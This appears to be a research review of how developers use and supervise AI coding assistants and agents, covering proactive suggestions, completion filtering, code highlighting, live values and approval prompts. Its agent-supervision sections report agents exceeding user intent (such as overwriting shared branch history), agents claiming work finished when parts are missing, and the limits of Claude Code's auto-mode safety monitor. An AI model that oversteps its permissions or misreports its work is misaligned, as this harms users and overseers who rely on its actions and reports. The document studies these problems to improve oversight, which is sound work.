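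*AI Where It Matters* (2025), a companion paper on the same survey, reports which five priorities respondents chose from a list of eight. Reliability and safety came first at 85%, followed by privacy and security at 77% and transparency at 72%. Steerability, or how well people can direct the AI, received 67%. Random choices would have given every item 62.5%, so the steerability result is weak evidence of demand for control.

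Choudhuri and colleagues expect part of the boundary to last even as models improve, because it excludes AI from some tasks that developers thought it could plausibly do. Writing code may not remain one of those tasks. One respondent in 2025 refused to let AI write code because that was the part they enjoyed. In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*). One said they now spent their time on architecture and judgement instead of code, and 12.4% of the answers described new kinds of work, such as directing agents or setting standards for them. The two individual respondents both kept the judgement for themselves, but two people don't establish a trend, and the later question was about new abilities rather than limits.

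### Requests that conflict

Developers want assistants to take more initiative but interrupt less. One person Sergeyuk and colleagues interviewed wanted the assistant to ask unprompted questions during work, such as "Did you realize you just created an out-of-bounds condition?" Many of Wang and colleagues' interviewees got too few suggestions when they wanted help and too many when they didn't.

Whether a warning is worth the interruption depends largely on how often such warnings are right and what they prevent. Suppose each warning takes 20 seconds to read and one in ten points to a real bug. The developer then spends 200 seconds reading warnings for every bug found, which is worthwhile if the bug would have taken an hour to track down. If the warnings concern naming style, reading them wastes time, even before counting the lost concentration. A request for "proactive help" doesn't specify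 which warnings justify an interruption, and only trials with working tools can establish whether better timing would let developers get such help without losing concentration.

Giving an assistant more context can reduce privacy. The interviewees wanted assistants that knew the whole project, and some wanted connections to email, support tickets and company documentation. Others worked under rules against sending data to the cloud. Running a model on the company's own machines avoids sending data to an outside provider, but the model may be less capable than the best ones available online. Letting developers see and edit the context would help them keep out sensitive files, but it would also give them more to check. Records of AI use can also reduce privacy. Cursor Blame shows what percentage of a change came from each model and each person, which is useful to reviewers, but managers could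 also use it to rank staff.

More control requires more setup. Spending 30 seconds adjusting context sliders before each request is only worthwhile if it saves at least that much time on corrections. Extra options could also deter the non-users who already felt they had no time to learn the tools. Defaults for each project would reduce the setup. Some participants in Koshchenko and colleagues' sessions also suggested profiles that would change several settings at once for tasks such as reviewing or explaining code. But a forgotten default can be harder to notice than an instruction in the current prompt.

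### Why a request doesn't prove that a feature would help

Developers can rate a setting as useful without giving it the time and attention needed to use it. Koshchenko and colleagues warn that developers may rarely use options they rate highly, and Choudhuri and colleagues say their wish list records preferences and does not predict adoption.

Features that developers want, such as confidence scores, can also mislead them. The models that Spiess and colleagues tested often assigned high confidence to code that failed, so a developer who used the scores to decide what to check might check the wrong code. Newer models may give more reliable scores, but developers' demand for scores is not evidence of that.

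Developers often ask for a particular solution when another would work better. Someone whose assistant keeps leaving out a relevant file may ask for a way to add files by hand. An agent that finds the file by itself solves the same problem with less effort from the developer, who may still want to see what it found.

Developers can't ask for help with problems they haven't noticed. The professional developers in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment seldom asked Copilot about security, although none of their solutions was fully secure. If asked what they wanted from an assistant, they might not have ranked a security review highly.

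## Interface designs tested with developers

Researchers have built and tested prototypes of several features developers request. Some offer help at a better moment or hold back help the developer probably doesn't want. Others make generated code easier to check by marking doubtful parts, showing what the code does when it runs, or explaining it.

### Hiding completions that developers would reject

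Reading an inline completion takes time even if the developer then rejects it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out when showing one saves time on average. The developer's chance of accepting it has to be higher than a threshold *T*:

*T* = (*V* + *L*) ÷ (*W* − *E*)

Here *V* is the time to check the suggestion, *L* the time spent waiting for it, *W* the time to write the code after rejecting it, and *E* the time to edit the code after accepting it. If checking takes six seconds, writing takes 40, editing takes ten and there is no wait, the threshold is 6 ÷ 30, or 20%. Unlike the earlier sum, this formula leaves out the consequences of accepting an error without noticing it.

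The researchers could predict how long programmers would spend checking a suggestion little better than by always guessing the median, so they predicted only whether programmers would accept it. They trained their models on Copilot records from 535 Microsoft programmers working in Python, who saw about 169,000 suggestions. The inputs included the code, the suggestion and its length, Copilot's confidence, and the programmer's previous five actions. One model makes its prediction before Copilot has generated anything, so Copilot can skip generating a suggestion if, for example, the programmer has just rejected 30 in a row. If that model is too uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model uses it to make a new prediction.

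On records kept back from training, a cautious setting would have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9%, of which they had rejected 91.3%. Programmers rejected 77.5% of all suggestions, so even hiding suggestions at random would have been right about that often. The aggressive setting would have hidden about a fifth of the suggestions programmers accepted, compared with about 6% for the cautious one.

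Mozannar and colleagues estimate that the aggressive setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expect this estimate is too high. Their formula subtracts only some of the accepted suggestions that the filter would have hidden. Subtracting all of them gives a rate of 38%.

A programmer's current activity seems to matter a lot in predicting whether they will accept a suggestion. In the researchers' earlier study of 21 Copilot users, adding the participants' activity labels raised prediction accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%. However, an editor can't observe these activities directly, and some labels may reveal whether the suggestion was accepted. For example, a programmer who "deferred thought" about a suggestion had probably accepted it.

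The same paper tests what happens when a tool uses predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. The researchers took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and had a model pick the version it predicted programmers were most likely to accept. When the prompt already contained some of the solution, the model often picked a fragment. For at least 40 problems, it picked a single token, such as `return` without a value.

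De Moor and colleagues trained their filter to allow completions that developers had accepted. They also trained it to allow those that developers had requested with a key press and then rejected, because the key press showed that the developer wanted help at that moment. A model that used only details such as the programming language and the time since the last completion caught 1.4% of unwanted completions, while one that used the code around the cursor caught 73.1%.

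The researchers then compared four filters with no filter in a two-week test with 34 developers. The best filter blocked 34.4% of requests and had an acceptance rate of 1.44%, compared with 1.42% without a filter. The published table doesn't make clear whether these rates are shares of the completions that developers saw, as the paper's description suggests, or of all requests. If they are shares of completions seen, hiding a third of them at random would have worked about as well. If they are shares of all requests, the filter removed a third of the completions without reducing the number accepted. No version had more than about 240 acceptances, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

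JetBrains' later, larger test with Kotlin users shows that a filter can reduce the number of completions. But neither Mozannar and colleagues' replay of old records nor the test with 34 developers measured whether people finished sooner or concentrated better, the main reasons to hide completions.

### Proactive chat and agents in the laboratory

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat panel that offers unrequested suggestions, such as fixing a bug elsewhere in the file or adding a test. The panel waits until the programmer has been inactive for five seconds and at least 20 seconds have passed since the last suggestion or chat message. Then it lists three suggestions, each as a one-line summary that the programmer can expand. If the program fails when run, suggestions appear immediately.

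Sixty-five students programmed for 20 minutes with one of three versions of this panel and for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant.

| Version | Increase in test cases passed | Share who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the change as a diff | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

The third version waited five seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and listed five at a time. Participants called it distracting and annoying, even though they passed more tests with it than with ordinary chat. It also left out some of the instructions that guided the model, so frequency may not fully explain the difference in preference.

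Only the proactive panel could see participants' code, so its initiative may not be why they passed more tests with it. One participant described the ordinary chat as "pretty useless because it didn't have any of the context". Chat panels in today's IDEs can read the open file, so comparing the proactive panel with one of those would be more informative.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compares three versions of an assistant that all used the same model and basic instructions. Eighteen computer science students wrote three small Python programs. One version responded only to requests, and another also sent messages and edited code without being asked. The third did all of this and also showed the AI's cursor and current activity in the editor, and let participants hold conversations beside the relevant lines of code.

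Participants spent an average of 34.5 seconds interpreting each response from the version that waited for requests, compared with 19.8 and 18.7 seconds for the two proactive versions. They took about the same time to finish the tasks with all three. The proactive versions started many more interactions, so less time on each one doesn't mean less time overall. Participants also rated the proactive versions as much more disruptive. On a seven-point scale, the version with the visible cursor scored 3.78 and the other proactive version 4.61, compared with 1.56 for the version that waited for requests. The difference between the two proactive versions was not significant.

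The study also compared different moments for offering help. Of 398 unrequested offers, participants engaged with 53%, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They engaged most often after pasting or changing several lines (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). They ignored about half of the offers that followed a completed block of code. Many of those offers only acknowledged the code and asked if participants needed more help.

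Long pauses were a poor signal for when the assistant should step in, because participants who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. Chen and colleagues' panel responded to much shorter pauses, and most participants liked it at the lower frequency. A collapsed summary at the side is probably easier to ignore than an agent that starts editing the code.

### ProAIDE in professional work

Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested proactive AI help in developers' ordinary work. In May and early June 2025, professional developers used ProAIDE, a feature of the JetBrains IDE Fleet, for five working days. Fifteen completed the study. ProAIDE offers suggestions about code quality when a request to the AI seems ambiguous, when the developer declines an AI edit, and when they commit changes. It shows a small notice, which the developer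 can open, dismiss or ignore.

| Moment | Number of offers | Share opened |
|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% |
| After an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% |
| After a declined edit | 39 | 31% |

Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers made after a declined edit, and one said the offers felt "like advertisement". Kuo and colleagues conclude that timing is critical and that developers are most receptive when they have finished a unit of work. The results from the student study are mostly consistent with this, since running a program is also a natural break.

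ProAIDE's offers differed in content as well as timing. It offered to review finished work after a commit, but it offered more help after a declined edit, when the developer had just turned its help down. A fairer test of timing would make the same offer at different moments. Ambiguous requests led to only 35 offers, so the gap between 46% and 52% could easily be due to chance.

The number of active machines fell from 18 on the first day to eight on the fifth. Engagement rates stayed fairly steady, which the researchers take as a sign that interest went beyond novelty, but the people who found the offers annoying may have stopped taking part. A few developers who commit often could also account for many of the 155 offers made after commits.

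Developers in the study took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret proactive suggestions and 101.4 seconds for those they had requested. The researchers measured the time from when a code snippet appeared until the developer pressed Accept or Copy, which leaves out suggestions that developers read and rejected. A short time could mean that a suggestion was easy to check or that the developer barely checked it. The researchers had no access to the code, so they could not find out whether it was correct.

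The two kinds of session also contained different kinds of code. In 42% of the requested sessions, the developer received an example snippet that they had to adapt, compared with 15% of the proactive ones. Most proactive suggestions were patches that the developer could apply directly. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that this probably contributed to the difference in time.

The reported significance (p = 0.0016) deserves little weight because the researchers used a test for matched pairs on sessions that had no natural match. They had 33 proactive sessions and 50 requested ones, so they randomly drew 33 from each group. The difference is still large and in the same direction as in the student study, so unrequested suggestions probably take less time to handle. Neither study shows that developers judge them as accurately as requested ones.

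Participants found ProAIDE easy to use, giving it an average of 72.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and 66% said it helped them finish tasks faster. Only 27% rated its suggestions as reliable.

### Highlighting code that may be wrong

Developers often ask for highlighting of doubtful code, but an editor needs some way to identify it. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared highlighting tokens to which the model gave a low probability with highlighting tokens that programmers are likely to edit.

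Highlighting code that is likely to be edited can give very different results from highlighting code to which the model gave a low probability. In one task, the program had to convert a number to base 7, but the generated code added an extra zero to every answer. The method based on likely edits highlighted only that zero, while the method based on probability highlighted correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`. A low probability may simply mean that the model could have written the code in several ways. For example, many names would do for a variable.

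Thirty employees of a large technology company each did three Python tasks, with up to ten minutes for each. Every task came with a faulty completion. They did one task with each of the two kinds of highlighting and one with none.

| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

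Highlighting low-probability tokens brought no clear benefit. Participants were significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when low-probability tokens were, but the improvement from highlighting likely edits over no highlights was borderline (p = 0.066). The time limit may have hidden a larger difference, since 44% of participants reached it with likely edits highlighted, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions. The differences in tests passed were not significant.

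Highlights affected where participants made changes. They edited or removed about 65% of the tokens highlighted as likely edits, compared with 47% when those tokens weren't highlighted. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%, so participants didn't just change whatever the editor highlighted.

Even a good highlight could make people stop looking for errors too early. In the base 7 task, removing the highlighted zero was enough to pass all the tests but left an error in one unusual case. Three of nine participants with this highlight submitted code with that error, a similar share to the other groups (three of 10 and two of 11), but they submitted it sooner. The numbers are too small to show whether the highlight encouraged over-reliance.

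The experiment's biggest limitation is how the researchers predicted likely edits. They asked nine other programmers to repair the same completions, with six programmers per task, and highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed. This is a reasonable way to test whether good highlights would help, but an editor has to predict edits to code that nobody has repaired yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest learning to do this from large-scale usage records. Tools can already highlight low-probability tokens, but the results for those highlights suggest that an uncertainty display won't necessarily help.

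### Showing what the code does

Developers can also check code by running it, but they may have to add print statements and match the output to the right lines. Live programming removes most of this work by showing the values of variables beside each line and updating them as the developer edits. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) combined such a display with an AI assistant in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*.

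Seventeen people, 15 of them students, worked on two tasks, each with five AI suggestions. Eight participants had a live display, while the other nine could only run the code and read its output. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions handled ties correctly. The other task was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, and two of its suggestions were correct.

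All six failures to judge the suggestions properly occurred in the group without the live display. Three participants accepted a wrong answer to the letter task, and three ran out of time on the table task before working out which suggestions were right. The difference between the groups was not significant on either task (p = 0.206 for each). One person failed on both, so five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, and none of the eight with it did. A standard test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.03, but it is easy to find a favourable comparison after seeing the results. The experiment is encouraging, but it doesn't establish Ferdowsi and colleagues' conclusion that live programming leads to more accurate judgements.

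The display changed how participants checked suggestions. On the table task, participants who had the display spent 14% of their time in the panel that listed the suggestions, compared with 30% for the other group, and reported less mental effort and frustration. Programmers learn little from reading unfamiliar library calls but can easily inspect their results. On the letter task, neither difference was significant, partly because participants who spotted the problem then had to fix it. The display did not make participants significantly faster on either task.

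Live values also show results only for the inputs the developer tries. If the basket function contains `if quantity < 0` instead of `if quantity <= 0`, a run with a quantity of 3 looks fine, and only a run with zero exposes the mistake. The researchers used only small, self-contained programs because live programming has limited support for complex ones. A function that needs a database and a logged-in customer would take more work to set up.

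### Explanations beside the code

Ivie, a tool that Yan and colleagues presented in 2024, attaches short explanations to newly generated code, so developers don't have to switch to a chat panel for them. In their review, Sergeyuk and colleagues cite Ivie to support the idea that explanation tools can make AI-written code more usable and improve its quality in the long run.

Explanations may be most useful when combined with other aids. Some participants in the highlighting experiment could see where the problem was but not what to do about it. One said, "I do not know if I need to delete it or add something". But people differ in how much they want to read. ProAIDE gave a short reason for each suggestion, and one developer wanted more detailed comments while another wanted no explanation.

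Explanations can also mislead. In the live programming study, one participant without the display chose a suggestion for the letter task largely because of its comments. According to one comment, the code resolved ties alphabetically, but it did not. A useful test would therefore include wrong explanations and measure how often they persuade people to accept faulty code.

### Effort, errors and satisfaction

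| Design | Effort of checking | Errors or test results | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering completions | About a third fewer to read in one live test | No data | No data |
| Proactive chat panel | No data | 12% to 18% more tests passed, but ordinary chat couldn't see the code | 80% to 90% preferred it, or 47% with frequent suggestions |
| Proactive agent in the editor | 19 to 20 seconds per response instead of 35 | No data on missed errors; tasks took equally long | More disruptive |
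| ProAIDE | 45 seconds to use a suggestion instead of 101 | No data | Easy to use, but few found it reliable |
| Highlighting likely edits | Slightly faster, borderline | More tests passed, not significant | Neutral on the highlights |
| Highlighting low-probability tokens | No clear gain | No clear gain | Slightly negative on the highlights |
| Live run-time values | Less effort in one of two tasks | Fewer failures to judge code, not significant | Some found them useful for comparing suggestions |

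There is better evidence that these designs reduce effort than that they help people catch errors. The evidence for easier checking is clearest for live values, though only for one kind of task. The times for proactive suggestions are harder to interpret because people also get faster when they check less. Of these designs, ProAIDE relies most on evidence of satisfaction, since the researchers did not measure its effect on the code.

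The highlighting and live programming experiments are the most relevant to error detection because the researchers knew what was wrong with the code. Both used models from 2022, and most or all of the suggestions contained errors, so participants had more reason to study the displays closely than developers using a better model would.

Showing live values seems the most promising way to help developers catch errors, because the values come from running the code and don't depend on a model detecting errors in its own output. But someone still has to choose an input that exposes the error, and an assistant that has misunderstood the request might not choose one.

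## Developers supervising coding agents

A developer using inline completion judges a few lines of code before adding them to a file, but one supervising a coding agent has to judge a large change, often across several files, as well as the actions the agent took to produce it. While adding a quantity check to `add_to_basket`, an agent might read a file of passwords, send a request to an outside service or delete rows from a shared database, and none of these actions would appear in the diff.

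Reviewing code and approving actions take different kinds of judgement. Developers review code after the agent has written it, and can reread it or show it to a colleague. Approval prompts come during the work, and the developer has to predict what a command will do before it runs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user message set off about ten agent actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

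### A survey of 203 agent users

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers about both jobs. In August and September 2026, they recruited people who use coding agents, first through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants could receive $6.

The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203. They first removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated or otherwise unusable, including five from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. They then removed 251 that took less than 13 minutes to complete, although the survey was designed to take 20 to 30, and another seven after reading them closely. All 251 fast responses came from the social media channel, where completion times fell into two distinct groups.

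Such heavy screening was probably necessary, but it may have removed some genuine developers who answered quickly and missed some careful fakes. The main results pointed in the same direction in both channels, which is reassuring. The sample still isn't representative of developers in general, because about 64% lived in the United States, half used agents daily, and nobody who had given up on agents could take part.

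Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. The share who chose 4 or 5 ranged from 34% for planning to 53% for testing. To see where the variation came from, the researchers split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in autonomy ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Knowing who is supervising the agent is therefore more useful than knowing whether it is writing tests or planning. But the remaining 70.3% includes cases where one developer gives agents freedom in testing but not in planning and another does the opposite. Some of the 27.6% may also reflect how people use rating scales, since someone who tends to pick high numbers gives the same ratings as someone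 who grants a lot of autonomy.

Developers said they stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. This could mean that risky commands are rarer than misunderstandings, or that developers notice them less often.

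### Careful with code, less careful with actions

The survey listed seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or changing production settings. 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving the agent's actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was small, and careful reviewers' odds of doing this could have been anywhere from less than half those of the others to somewhat higher.

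The 61% includes anyone who approves every web search without checking it but studies every deletion, which may be a sensible way to divide one's attention, so the figure is less alarming than it may sound. Carelessness also seems concentrated in certain developers. If the seven types were independent, and 21% of developers were careless about each, about 81% would be careless about at least one. The actual figure of 64% means that many developers are careless about several types, while about a third are seldom careless about any.

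Other approval habits are harder to justify. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and showed no sign of using more safeguards to compensate. Those who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did. Among people who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

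Knowing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Developers who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The researchers did not measure how many prompts each person received. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have little record to check later.

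### What Claude Code's records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses session records from Claude Code rather than surveys, whose respondents may misremember what they do. At the time, users approved each action by default but could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or the user stops it.

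Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when needed. This is calibrated trust if they step in at the right moments. However, a user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user with automatic approval has to interrupt the agent. Some of the experienced users' extra interruptions may therefore have replaced refusals without adding oversight.

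Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users who reached 750 sessions probably liked the tool more than those who left early, so the trend may partly reflect who kept using it.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This can save a developer from watching constantly, but only when the agent recognises that it is unsure. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents were often confident about patches that failed.

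### Calibrated trust or fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading approval prompts after seeing too many. Anthropic has cited high approval rates as a sign of it, reporting 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But if 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful developer would also approve 97, so testing for fatigue requires measuring how often developers catch the harmful requests.

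To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, though it never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model screens the agent's actions. The published totals imply these results:

| Who caught the dangerous command | Number of commands |
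|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Auto mode only | 800 |
| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% and auto mode caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The commands were no less dangerous later on, so the decline looks much more like fatigue than calibrated trust. However, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

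Developers are probably more careful at work and would catch more than 13.6%. The testers were not risking their own projects, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But even if developers at work caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% believed they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

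Of the 107, 77% checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all (98%) were more willing to allow read-only access. That is reasonable for ordinary source files, but an agent that can read a password and use the internet can leak the password without changing any file.

Poor information can cause bad approvals even when the developer is alert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these and uninformative prompts to 31; some involved both. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

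The evidence suggests that both explanations are right, but for different habits. Developers who let an agent edit freely in an isolated folder and read the diff afterwards may have well-calibrated trust. Those who keep approval prompts on but approve them without reading are still interrupted and get very little protection.

### How makers changed approval prompts

Many users had already reduced the number of permission prompts they saw. According to Anthropic, by mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

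In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without the user's approval. A separate model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

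The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't affect its decision. A fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check re-examines whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic reports that in tests of an early version, the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

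The same version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had given permission. For instance, it could treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. A developer who read the prompt would know what they had meant by the request. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

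Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) concluded that every method then in commercial use for reducing approval prompts either let agents do more unchecked or depended on a correctly configured sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. It said that only screening by risk promised both few prompts and high security, but that this approach was confined to research. Auto mode has since brought it into ordinary use.

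### Who decides and who does the work

For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt first studied writing and a recorded session by four prominent programmers who adopted agents early in 2025. All four kept the decisions about goals and quality and held themselves fully accountable. The researchers then surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026, mostly in Germany, and asked who should do each of 19 tasks. These are some of the averages for the 171 who used agents:

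| Task | Average, from 1 (human alone) to 5 (agent alone) |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a change is ready to ship | 1.71 |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 2.12 |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 2.75 |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 3.01 |
| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | 3.21 |
| Implementing a change and checking it with tests | 3.72 |
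| Building throwaway prototypes | 4.17 |

Most survey answers matched what the researchers expected based on the four early adopters. Among agent users, the exceptions were judging which information matters and splitting up the work, which were human tasks in 2025 but are now shared with the agent. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* attributes this change to better agents. That is plausible, but the difference could have other causes because the comparison is between four well-known programmers and a broad survey.

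Anthropic found a similar division in its session records. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. A model classified the decisions, so the percentages are approximate.

People who knew more about the task also delegated more of the work. Each message from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Users with at least intermediate expertise also achieved verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, about twice as often as novices. Delegating a lot is therefore not necessarily careless. But the model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, and users may have looked more expert because their sessions went smoothly.

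Developers want to stay more involved when the work is hard to check. In the role survey, 34% of agent users preferred to collaborate closely with the agent on a familiar task with an obvious right answer, compared with 78% on an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements. Others preferred to divide the work and inspect the result. Some respondents used "collaboration" to mean the whole process, including stages the agent completes alone, so developers who say they "collaborate with the agent" may have different amounts of supervision in mind.

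### Planning, watching and reviewing

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewees set rules in advance, planned with the agent, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the result.

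Developers put effort into planning. They discussed designs with the agent, broke large tasks into small ones and sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves to show what they wanted. They did this partly to make the later review easier. One developer learned not to let an agent work entirely alone after it made an important technical decision in one part of a project and contradicted it hours later in another.

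Developers in the earlier study rarely watched agents work, probably because small tasks finished quickly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues a year later, 57% of respondents said they watched the output and intervened when needed. Developers may have started watching more as agents took on longer tasks, but the two groups differed and the survey relies on self-reports. Intervening didn't always help. One interviewee found that a redirected agent seldom got back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

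Developers found the agent's code harder to review than their own. They had to work out the reasoning behind unfamiliar code, and one spent a long time trying to change a font size. They also had to review the whole change again after each correction, because the agent might have altered something else. How much they read depended on the project. One developer approved every line in a large existing system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

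Other observations of developers at work also suggest that close involvement helps. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, links success with agents to active, repeated involvement by the developer. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which combines field observations with a survey, found that experienced developers rarely accept what an agent produces in one go, because they consider doing so unreliable. Instead, they steer the agent and edit its code. Both studies predate the more dependable agents of 2026, so developers may need to step in less often now.

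A developer's position in a project seems to matter too. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 agent-written pull requests in open-source projects, using data up to August 2025. It classified the 390 developers with the largest shares of their projects' pull requests and reviews as core contributors, and the other 1,311 as peripheral.

| | Core | Peripheral |
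|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Accepted after the developer modified them | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged without any automated checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Core contributors also commented more in review and used agents most for documentation and tests, whereas peripheral contributors used them evenly for documentation, tests, new features and bug fixes. The findings may mean that people with more responsibility for a project check more carefully, but the researchers did not separate developers' habits from differences between projects, some of which may have no automated checks to run. Peripheral contributors aren't necessarily inexperienced programmers either, since a senior engineer may contribute only occasionally to someone else's project.

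### Less work, but demanding work

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said agents reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. Respondents most often gave these ratings to reviewing unfamiliar code (59%), keeping track of changes spread over several files, sessions or agents (58%), and not knowing whether the output was right and complete (57%).

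These answers are compatible, because an agent can take over hours of routine typing and leave the developer with one difficult hour of review. The survey had no question about how demanding the same work would have been by hand, so it can't show that supervision is harder than programming. The 83% figure should also be treated with caution, because developers in METR's first trial believed they had saved time when they had lost it.

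Agents also add to developers' work by reporting that they have finished when parts are missing or broken, which about 41% of respondents saw often. Half admitted that they sometimes accepted code without fully understanding it because rewriting it would have taken too long. Nearly as many (46%) worried that they might have to answer for code they didn't fully understand or no longer considered their own. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents alongside other work, or to handle approval requests and interruptions, were somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't understand. These correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.22), and either factor could be causing the other.

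### Making agents easier to supervise

In the survey, 175 people gave usable answers to a question about what would make developers give agents more autonomy. Two thirds wanted more reliable work, and 59% wanted at least one of three other things: to see what the agent was doing and why (35%), to limit what it could do (34%) or to undo its mistakes (19%). One respondent summed these up as "bounded, observable and reversible". These requests were less common in answers to a question about the single thing respondents would most like to fix or add, so they may matter most to people considering handing over more control.

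Existing remedies address different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan first | Misunderstandings, before the agent writes code | Later departures from the plan |
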